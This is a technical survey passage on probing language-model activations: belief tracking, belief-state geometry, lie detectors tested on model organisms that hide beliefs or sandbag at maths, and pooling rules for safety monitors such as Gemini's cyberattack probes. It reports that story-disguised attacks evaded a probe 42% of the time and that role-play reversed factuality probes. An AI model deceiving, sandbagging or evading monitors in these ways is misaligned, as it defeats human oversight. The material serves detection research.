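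The researchers also varied the prompt by adding ten random tokens, specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story, spelling out the character's initial belief, or adding a statement from an unrelated story. None of these changes affects the right answer, but some lowered the accuracy of probes for the character's view. The observer's view was fairly stable, according to a summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). This may be because the observer's view depends only on what happened, while the character's view also depends on who saw it.

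*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applies the same kind of head probe to models that process images or video as well as text and again finds that a linear rule can separate the combinations of beliefs.

### How the model finds the answer

More recent studies have copied activations from one story into another to trace how models answer such questions. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink; for example, Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee. Llama-3-70B-Instruct marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model uses these marks to work out that the answer is the second drink. It then looks back at that drink to retrieve the word "coffee".

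To test this account, the researchers used a second story in which the first drink, tea, was the correct answer. They copied the activation at the last token of this story into the run on Bob and Carla's story. When they copied it at a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in Bob and Carla's story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea". The earlier activation therefore held a pointer to the first drink, and the later one held the word itself. A probe that looks for the name of the drink at layer 40 could fail even though the model has already determined which drink is the answer.

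When the story mentions that one character can see the other, the model creates another mark linking them. It uses this mark to retrieve what the observed character did and update its representation of the observer's belief.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models keep belief and reality apart, using sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found a small set of directions that controls which colour the model names when asked about Anna's belief. The same directions had 89% to 95% as much control over its answers about reality, so they seem to store a colour without marking it as believed or real. Other directions, at the end of the question, select which of the two colours the model reports. A probe on the first set could read "blue" without showing whether the cup is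 blue or Anna only believes it is.

The mechanism may not be specific to minds either. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared three kinds of outdated record in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- a character who has not seen an object move
- a photograph taken before the object moved
- a Python variable that still holds a copy of a list after the original has changed

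Largely the same heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, responded when a record no longer matched the current state. The researchers computed a steering direction from each kind of record. On belief questions, the direction from photographs shifted the model's output scores towards the other answer by 23.2 points, slightly more than the direction from beliefs (20.9), while the direction from code shifted them by 15.6. The belief direction transferred less well to code, where it had 36% of the effect of code's own direction.

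Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has a mechanism specific to beliefs. A probe that separates false-belief stories from true-belief stories may be detecting any outdated record. Testing it on stories about outdated photographs would show whether it responds only to beliefs.

### Belief as a probability distribution

In statistics, a belief state is a set of probabilities over things one can't observe directly. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studied belief states in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. The researchers designed the process that generated each sequence, so they could calculate exactly what an ideal observer should believe after every token.

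One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. The process has three hidden states. In $S_0$ it writes 0 and moves to $S_1$, in $S_1$ it writes 1 and moves to $S_R$, and in $S_R$ it writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to $S_0$. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to infer the state from the tokens. If $\eta$ is the row of current probabilities and $x$ is the next token, the new probabilities are

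$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where the entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of writing $x$ and moving to state $j$ when the process is in state $i$. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and reads a 1. The process cannot have been in $S_0$, which writes only 0. The probability that it was in $S_1$ and wrote 1 is 1/3, and the probability that it was in $S_R$ and wrote 1 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their total of 1/2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the process has moved to $S_R$ and 1/3 that it has moved to $S_0$. The table continues the calculation.

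| Tokens read | $S_0$ | $S_1$ | $S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

After either "1, 0" or "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the two belief states differ, and the difference affects the prediction one token later. A model that kept only its next-token prediction would lose the information needed for it.

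To look for belief states in a transformer, Shai and colleagues saved its activation $a$ after each sequence and calculated the correct probabilities $b$. They then used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and constants $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert b_i - (Wa_i + c)\rVert^2.$$

For three hidden states, this amounts to three linear probes, each predicting the probability of one state instead of a yes-or-no label. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

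The main test used the Mess3 process, whose belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The regression recovered this pattern from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final activation. It still did so when the researchers fitted it on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, all the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary data.

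A second process writes two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The regression failed at every individual layer, including the last, but it recovered the belief states when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. The distances between the recovered points matched those between the true belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Next-token predictions alone explained these distances much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.31.

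Later tokens can attend to the lower layers, so a distinction that disappears at the top can still be useful. A single-layer probe would miss this information, even though the model has it. However, joining the layers gives the regression at least four times as many weights, which makes a good fit easier to get. The held-out test above covered only Mess3.

An intermediate layer may also contain an unfinished calculation. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that in transformers trained on Mess3, the activations between attention and the MLP form a different fractal from the correct belief states, and only the final output matches those states.

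These four-layer transformers learned processes with three to five hidden states. Natural language would need far more states than an activation has entries, so a language model could store its belief state only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformers use these representations to update their beliefs.

This kind of belief state is about what text is likely to follow. A model must track what flat-earthers say to predict a flat-earther's next sentence, so we can't infer from this tracking whether the model itself believes the Earth is flat.

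### Four conditions for a model's own beliefs

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for counting an internal representation as the model's own belief. A representation can meet these conditions to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* means that a probe for the representation gives the right answer on matters the model can be expected to know. Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers were accurate on ordinary statements but not on negated ones. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners, so a probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would also pass.

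*Coherence* requires consistent answers when a sentence is negated, rephrased or combined with another. Researchers can test this without knowing which answers are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but believing that it is both even and odd is incoherent. Burns and colleagues trained their probes mainly to meet a condition of this kind, but a probe can also meet it by tracking another property, such as what is true in some imaginary world.

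*Uniformity* requires that the same method of reading work across subjects. *The Geometry of Truth* reports different truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations, which Herrmann and Levinstein saw as weak evidence against uniformity. Later work has found directions that fit many domains, though they may be sums of more specialised ones. A uniform method can still read different layers for different kinds of sentence, as long as it specifies which layer to use for each. For example, probes for logically complex sentences work better at later layers, perhaps because a model must evaluate "A" and "B" before it can evaluate "A and B".

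*Use* means that the representation guides the model's output in the way a belief should. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If we change its activations so that it represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, it should recommend something else. The interventions in *The Geometry of Truth* are evidence of use, but only for a model's judgments of whether statements are true. Use is harder to test in other outputs because a belief's effect depends on the model's goals. For example, a liar and an honest speaker both need accurate beliefs but use them to say different things.

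A more demanding test is to give copies of a model conflicting beliefs. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of invented documents about why people use chatbots. One set described users as mostly helpful to others, and another as exploitative. The researchers fitted a truth probe to the original model with statements about cities and translations, then applied it unchanged to the copies. On each copy's activations, the probe scored the claims from that copy's own documents as more true than the competing claims. The result held when the researchers negated the claims.

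Since the copies disagree about the same claims, the probe can't simply be tracking what is true. That also makes the result good evidence of uniformity and coherence. But a probe for familiar text might give similar results, because each copy was trained on thousands of documents that supported its own claims and not their negations. The evidence of use is indirect, because the copies behaved differently but this doesn't show that the probe's direction caused the behaviour. In a game about trust, the copy trained on exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 out of $10 to a person with a record of exploiting others and $7.19 to a random device with the same record.

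### Whose belief is it when the model plays a role?

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a probe's readings can reverse within a few exchanges. They trained a factuality probe for Gemma 3 27B on basic questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each followed by "Yes" or "No". When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the probe scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones.

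That probe may have learned which answer the model ought to give, instead of which answer is true. The researchers therefore added opposite-day questions, with their true labels, to the training data. The new probe worked on opposite-day questions but still failed in longer conversations. In one, the assistant praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same on basic science but reversed on questions about chakras. The model's answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. A monitor that relied on this probe would have missed the false answers.

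The chakra conversation was a script that the researchers put in Gemma's context as though Gemma had written it. A conversation about consciousness that Gemma did take part in had a similar effect.

The conversation may have changed the model's beliefs, or the probe may detect what the current character would sincerely assert. Lampinen and colleagues favour the second explanation, role-play, and two of their experiments support it. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth as the model took each side. A change of belief in response to evidence would be unlikely to reverse at every turn. The readings also changed much less when the context contained a science-fiction story instead of a conversation.

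The contrast with stories fits the work on Noor and Anna, where models kept a character's beliefs separate from reality. They seem to do this less when the character is the assistant itself. The effect was also smaller in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so it may grow with scale. But the study covers few conversations, and the right answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute.

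Role-play complicates lie detection. If a model plays a sincere believer in chakras, its false statements match the character's beliefs, so a probe that reads those beliefs won't flag them as lies. Whether they should count as lies depends on whether the model holds a different belief outside the role.

### "Did you lie?"

To test a lie detector properly, researchers need models that say one thing and believe another. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of 31 prompted models and 13 model organisms, Cooney examined seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to give that answer automatically.

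Cooney checked the beliefs of the 13 new organisms in their written reasoning. One kind believes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and chooses the feminine "allée". In new situations like this, the organisms with a hidden belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. Another kind deliberately does badly at mathematics, and it reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

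Cooney compared two probes. The instruction-pair probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method of pairing simple facts with instructions to be honest or deceptive. The follow-up probe reads activations at the token where the model answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?". A third detector uses only the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions, not its activations. The table gives median scores.

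| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probes' AUROC fell less than their balanced accuracy, so part of the problem is the threshold, which Cooney set so that 1% of ordinary chat replies would raise an alarm. Cooney also found an error in the threshold calibration code released with the original instruction-pair probe. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive replies the probe caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

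The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. Cooney gave the instructions that had defined the gender organisms to models that had not been fine-tuned, so that they told the same lies. The instruction-pair probe was still close to chance, so it apparently can't detect this kind of lie. The follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop in accuracy on the organisms.

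The checks on belief are imperfect. Verifying that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so the model organisms can only include lies that some method can already detect. They also learned from examples written under instructions to lie, and a model that came to lie in some other way might have different internal activations.

According to Cooney, a lie detector with even a moderate signal could help as one of several tools in an audit, but supporting a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence would require far better detectors. The best single-layer probe for GLM 5.1, a large open model, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91, even on prompted lies and after extensive tuning. Cooney suggests multi-layer probes as one possible improvement. A later study that trained a small network to weigh the layers did better on the same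 organisms.

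## Is one token position enough?

Reading the right token is often enough for a short text. One token is much less reliable when the relevant passage lies thousands of words before the end, or when a model writes a long reply and the signs of an error are clearest at the words that state the answer. To cover more of the text, a researcher can score every token with the probe and combine the scores, or append a question and read the activation where the model answers it.

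### Finding the right token

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to detect errors in models' free-form answers. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, a model might reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and carry on for several sentences. Only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. The researchers compared probes at different tokens, using validation data to choose the best layer for each. The table shows AUROCs for the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

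| Token read | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, mathematics | Llama, trivia | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| End of the whole reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| End of the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Probes worked best on the answer itself in all four cases, though the margin was only 0.02 for Llama on trivia. The signal was already fairly strong at the end of the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the answer. A probe at the end of the question can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, because the model hasn't written either yet. The drawback of reading at the answer is having to find it first, which Orgad and colleagues did with a separate prompt to a language model.

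The choice of token can matter in short prompts too. The probes in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) classify options as short-term or long-term. Their accuracy rose from about 93% to 99.2% when they read the last word of the option instead of the line break that ends every prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that last-token probes worked in the middle and late layers of five models, but were near chance in most layers of a sixth, Nemotron3-49B. For that model, the study also averages the scores of all the tokens.

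### What happens in long texts

The last token can attend to the whole text, but its attention weights must add up to 1, so a longer text leaves less attention for each passage. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured this in guardrails, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They hid a short unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. The share of unsafe texts that the guardrails caught fell from 76% to 25%. In the six guardrails they examined internally, the last token's attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5.

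Length alone had a smaller effect. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the whole text, detection fell only from 85% to 68%, and attention to the unsafe content did not fall. This evidence about probes is indirect, because the tests used whole models that give a verdict at the last token. But a last-token probe also relies on the model's attention to carry information from distant tokens to the last one.

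### Combining the scores of many tokens

Let $s_j$ be a linear probe's score for token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens. The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. For a linear probe, this gives the same result as scoring the average activation. Another option is to take the maximum. A moving average lies between the two:

$$m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)m_{j-1}, \qquad m_0 = 0,$$

where a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the newest token. The text's score is the highest value that $m_j$ reaches. A similar rule averages the scores in every window of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average.

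Attention pooling learns which tokens should count. Besides the weights that produce $s_j$, the probe has a second set of weights $q$, and its score is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j s_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{q\cdot h_k}},$$

where $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$. Training adjusts both sets of weights together. Some probes have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results. Others apply similar pooling to layers as well as tokens, as in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026).

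Suppose one token in a text has a score of 10 and all the others are neutral, with a score of 0. For attention pooling, suppose also that $q\cdot h_j$ is 5 for the high-scoring token and 0 for the others. The high-scoring token then gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of a neutral one.

| Rule | Score with 1,000 neutral tokens | Score with 100,000 neutral tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
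| Maximum | 10 | 10 |
| Highest moving average ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 5 | 5 |
| Highest ten-token average | 1 | 1 |
| Attention pooling | 1.29 | 0.015 |

Averaging almost erases the strong token's signal. Attention pooling preserves more of it, but 100,000 neutral tokens together still outweigh one token with 148 times the weight of each. Taking the maximum preserves the full signal at any length.

But taking the maximum also lets a single accidental high score flag a whole text. Suppose each token in a harmless text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold. If the tokens are independent, a 100-token text raises a false alarm about 1% of the time, a 1,000-token text about 10% of the time, and a 100,000-token text almost always. In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the false alarm rate rises more slowly with length. A higher threshold would reduce false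 alarms but miss weaker signals. Averaging over short windows, such as ten tokens, is a compromise because it smooths out isolated spikes but preserves a run of high scores that fills the window.

On texts of ordinary length, the best rule varies. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes consistently did poorly at detecting high-stakes conversations. They suggest that the stakes often depend on context from the whole conversation. Attention pooling did slightly better than the mean, except with little training data, when the mean did best. EleutherAI's *attention probes*, a 2025 comparison on two small Gemma models, found that the mean beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another. Attention pooling mostly matched the better of the two. Hazenoot and colleagues got their best results from the last token for environmental themes, and from the maximum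 of each entry of the activation across all tokens for social and governance themes.

### The Gemini study

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these rules on much longer texts. They wanted to use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

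They describe every probe by the same six steps. A probe takes the activations from one layer, transforms each token's activation separately, and computes one or more scores per token. The fourth and fifth steps aggregate each score over the tokens, and the last step combines the results into a single number. A mean linear probe leaves the activations unchanged, computes one score per token, and averages the scores over the tokens. The attention probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, so it isn't strictly a linear probe.

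The researchers trained most of the probes only on short texts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, which they made by surrounding a request with computer code. The table compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the same texts.

| Classifier | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless texts |
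|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean and attention probes missed nearly all the long attacks, as the worked example suggests. The moving average caught them but raised many false alarms. MultiMax, one of the new designs, takes the maximum of each head's scores and adds up the maxima. It also raised many false alarms, and a version with 20 heads did so on 82% of long harmless texts.

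The design that the researchers selected, rolling attention, applies attention pooling separately within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result:

$$\max_t\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}.$$

Weight is shared among only the ten tokens in a window, so the rest of the text can't dilute a strong token. In the worked example, this rule gives a score of 9.4 however long the text is. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it, tried about 2,500 designs and reached a similar error rate. Its best designs also took maxima over tokens.

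Plain attention pooling is still a good choice when the test texts resemble the training texts. On public datasets where they do, Kramár and colleagues found that it beat last-token logistic regression by about 3 points of AUROC, though part of the gain may come from its small neural network.

### Comparing and combining probes with a language model

Kramár and colleagues summarise performance on all their tests with a weighted error rate that penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. Rolling attention scored 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They write that one variant of rolling attention outperforms all the language models, but their results table lists that variant at 2.50%, which is worse than both Gemini models. The ranking depends on how heavily missed attacks are penalised. With a lower penalty, rolling attention scored 0.88%,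 ahead of Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. The uncertainties are also wide.

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Even attention pooling needs little work per token, because the probe can update its result as the text grows. If $A_n$ is the score after $n$ tokens and $Z_n$ is the sum of $e^{q\cdot h_j}$ so far, the next token changes them to

$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + e^{q\cdot h_{n+1}}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \frac{e^{q\cdot h_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}\,(s_{n+1}-A_n).$$

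The probe therefore doesn't have to store or reread earlier activations.

Combining the two methods worked best, as McKenzie and colleagues had also found. The error was lower than for either method alone when Flash judged only the roughly 8% of requests where the probe was uncertain. The combination could also have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the confidence intervals mostly overlap.

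Better pooling did not make the probes robust to deliberate evasion. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised attacks as part of a story, the rolling attention probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

### Asking a question and reading the answer

A researcher can give the model a question or instruction about the text so that it brings the relevant information together at one token, which avoids having to collect it from many. Tillman and Mossing (2025) call this prompted probing in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They describe the monitoring task to the model, then train a linear probe on the resulting activations. They recommend this when enough compute is available for the extra computation, because the probe needs less training data and generalises well.

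David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, studied which part of the instruction helps. They trained probes to detect malicious requests and tested each on a dataset it wasn't trained on. The table shows how much the AUROC changed, in hundredths, when they appended different texts and read the last token.

| Appended text | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
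| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| An instruction to classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 |

Asking for a classification improved the probes on Llama and Gemma, even when the labels were just "A" and "B" with no stated meaning. Naming the real categories helped mainly at very low false-alarm rates. Qwen gained little, perhaps because its probes were already near the maximum score. Appended instructions also improved most of the probes that pool over many tokens, so instructions and pooling can work together. The instruction adds only 29 tokens, and the system can discard them after the probe has read the activations, so they don't affect the reply.

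For lie detection, the appended question can ask about honesty directly. Cooney's follow-up probe uses "did you lie in the last message?" Its training examples include models that lied and then confessed, and others that lied and then denied it. An honest model and a lying one can both answer "no", so the probe can't rely on that word alone. Cooney tried other wordings, but "did you lie?" worked best.

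*Telling FIBS* (2026) applies the same principle to longer replies. After "Did you respond truthfully just now?", the reply "Yes, I was being straight with you" is true if the earlier exchange was honest and false if it was deceptive. About a third of the follow-up answers in the dataset use fixed phrases like this one. But identical replies don't guarantee that a probe detects lying. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes could still identify a model's instruction from replies that made no claim about the answer and so could not be lies.

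The effect of a follow-up question also varies between models. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) appends "Did you respond truthfully?" and a prefilled "Yes". For Llama models, the follow-up made no difference on one dataset, helped slightly on a second and helped a lot on a third. For Qwen models, it lowered the AUROC across the datasets.

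## What is gained by averaging or joining several layers?

A probe that combines several layers usually ranks examples slightly better than a probe on the best single layer, typically raising AUROC by 0.01 to 0.05. The gain depends mostly on whether the layers make different errors, and combining them poorly can give worse results than using one layer. Combining layers also reduces the need to pick the best layer, which is difficult because it varies.

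### The best layer varies

*Reading Between the Layers* (2026) finds the best layer for 25 models on 13 datasets. When the task was to classify texts, the best layer was in the first third of the model in 42.2% of runs. When the task was to compare two texts, it was more often a middle or late layer.

The choice of layer can also depend on which examples are in the training data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) repeats the choice eight times for each model, leaving out a different group of prompts each time. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the chosen layer ranged from 27 to 45.

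The best depth for a lie-detection probe depends on the kind of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* compares logistic regression probes at 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table shows their AUROCs.

| Kind of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing someone of a falsehood in a game | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 |
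| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The deeper layer was better for two kinds of lie and much worse for a third. Even choosing the better layer for each kind gives an average of only 0.54, barely above guessing. On the last kind, both probes ranked lies below honest answers, so averaging their scores would probably also rank them the wrong way round. Choosing or combining layers can't make up for training data that leads the probes to learn the wrong distinction.

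### Directions change with depth

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) computed the difference of means at every layer for 17 concepts in 29 models. For each of the 493 concept-model pairs, Henry found a stretch of layers around a peak in the separation between the two classes. The cosine similarity between the directions at the start and end of this stretch averaged 0.285. Estimation error alone would have lowered it only to about 0.97.

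*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports a similar change for steering directions in four models with 28 to 34 layers. The similarity between directions was about 0.5 for layers two apart and close to that of random directions for layers eight apart. The direction for a risk-taking persona was an exception, with a similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 even for layers 14 to 16 apart.

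Low cosine similarity can exaggerate the change, because probes with very different weights can still give similar scores. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) therefore also applies each layer's probe to the activations of other layers. The directions formed two groups, one in layers 2 to 17 and the other in layers 29 to 59. Probes from the later layers worked well on activations from other later layers, but probes transferred poorly between early and late layers.

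A probe generally needs different weights at distant layers, but those layers may still contain the same information. A model could rotate a concept's direction between layers while keeping the same evidence and the same noise, in which case a second layer would give the probe no new information.

Layers differ when the model deletes or overwrites information. In Shai and colleagues' work on belief states, one set of probabilities could be read only from all the layers together. The residual stream is a running total, so $h_3=h_2+u_3$, where $u_3$ is what layer 3 adds. If $u_3$ cancels some information in $h_2$, a probe on $h_3$ alone can't recover it, but a probe on both activations can.

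However, neighbouring layers share much of their noise because their activations overlap. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that many layers of a language model do similar work and that their errors partly average out. If so, the residual stream already does some of the averaging that a cross-layer probe would do.

### Formulas and parameter counts

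Tenney and colleagues' 2019 study of BERT used a learned weighted sum of the layers. With a linear probe on top, the score is

$$s = w\cdot\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_\ell h_\ell\Big)+b,$$

where the layer weights $a_\ell$ are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts them together with $w$ and $b$. The learned values of $a_\ell$ also indicate which layers the probe relies on, which is how Tenney and colleagues used them.

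A second method fits a separate probe at each layer and averages the scores:

$$s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(w_\ell\cdot h_\ell+b_\ell\big).$$

Stacking can replace the plain average with a second classifier that learns how much weight to give each layer's score. This classifier should learn from examples that the per-layer probes did not train on, or it may favour the layers whose probes overfitted most. Another option is to take a majority vote of the probes' yes-or-no predictions.

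The third method joins the activations of all the layers into one long vector and fits a single linear rule:

$$s = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\cdot h_\ell+b.$$

This looks almost the same as the average, but here training chooses all the weights together, so the weights at one layer can correct for noise at another. The table gives the parameter counts for a model with 80 layers and 8,192 entries per activation.

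| Rule | Parameters | Fitted together |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 8,193 | 8,193 |
| Learned weighted sum of layers | 8,273 | 8,273 |
| Average or vote of per-layer probes | 655,440 | 8,193 at each layer |
| Stacked per-layer probes | 655,521 | 8,193 at each layer, then 81 |
| One linear rule on joined layers | 655,361 | 655,361 |

With 2,000 training texts, the rule on joined layers has 328 parameters per text, compared with about 4 for a single layer. It therefore depends heavily on the penalty to avoid overfitting.

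The weighted sum has few parameters because it uses the same direction $w$ at every layer, which is a drawback if the concept's direction rotates between layers. Suppose two layers each have activations with two entries, all four entries have independent noise with variance 1, and the concept raises one entry by 1 at each layer. If it raises the first entry at both layers, averaging the activations keeps the gap of 1 between the classes and halves the noise variance, so the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.84.

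Now suppose that the concept raises the first entry at one layer and the second entry at the other. With layer weights $a$ and $1-a$, the gaps in the combined vector are $a$ and $1-a$, and each entry has a noise variance of $a^2+(1-a)^2$. The best linear probe on that vector has

$$d'^2 = \frac{a^2+(1-a)^2}{a^2+(1-a)^2} = 1,$$

where $d'$ is again the gap between the class averages divided by the standard deviation. The AUROC is therefore 0.76 whatever the layer weights, no better than one layer alone. Separate probes at the two layers would each read the right entry, and the average of their scores would still reach 0.84.

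A vote also ignores how confident each probe is. Three independent probes that are each 69% accurate reach 77% by majority vote. If their scores follow the bell curves assumed here, averaging the scores and applying one threshold gives 81%.

### How shared noise limits the gain

Suppose that two layers' probes each have a gap of 1 between the class averages and a standard deviation of 1, so each has an AUROC of 0.76. If their noise has correlation $\rho$, the average of the two scores still has a gap of 1, but its variance is

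$$\frac{1+1+2\rho}{4} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

With independent noise, the variance is 0.5 and $d'$ is $1/\sqrt{0.5}=1.41$, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 0.95 and $d'$ is only 1.03, which gives an AUROC of 0.77.

Adding more layers helps little if they all share the same noise. For $L$ equally good layers, each pair with correlation $\rho$, the average has

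$$d' = \sqrt{\frac{L}{1+(L-1)\rho}}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, even 80 layers reach an AUROC of only 0.77. At 0.5, they reach 0.84, the same as two independent layers.

Averaging does worst when one of the layers contains no signal. Suppose the second layer's score has the same distribution in both classes, but its noise has a correlation of 0.8 with the first layer's. Averaging halves the gap to 0.5 and leaves a variance of 0.9, so the AUROC falls to 0.65. A rule on the joined layers can instead subtract 0.8 times the second score from the first, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. This is the same calculation as in the earlier example of a corrected direction, with two layers in place of two entries.

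| Second layer | Correlation of noise | First layer alone | Average | Joined, ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the first | 0 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| As good as the first | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Only noise | 0 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Only noise | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Averaging in a weak layer can also make the result worse than using the stronger layer alone, even if the weak layer contains some signal. If the second layer has half the first layer's gap, averaging helps only when the correlation between the two is below 0.125.

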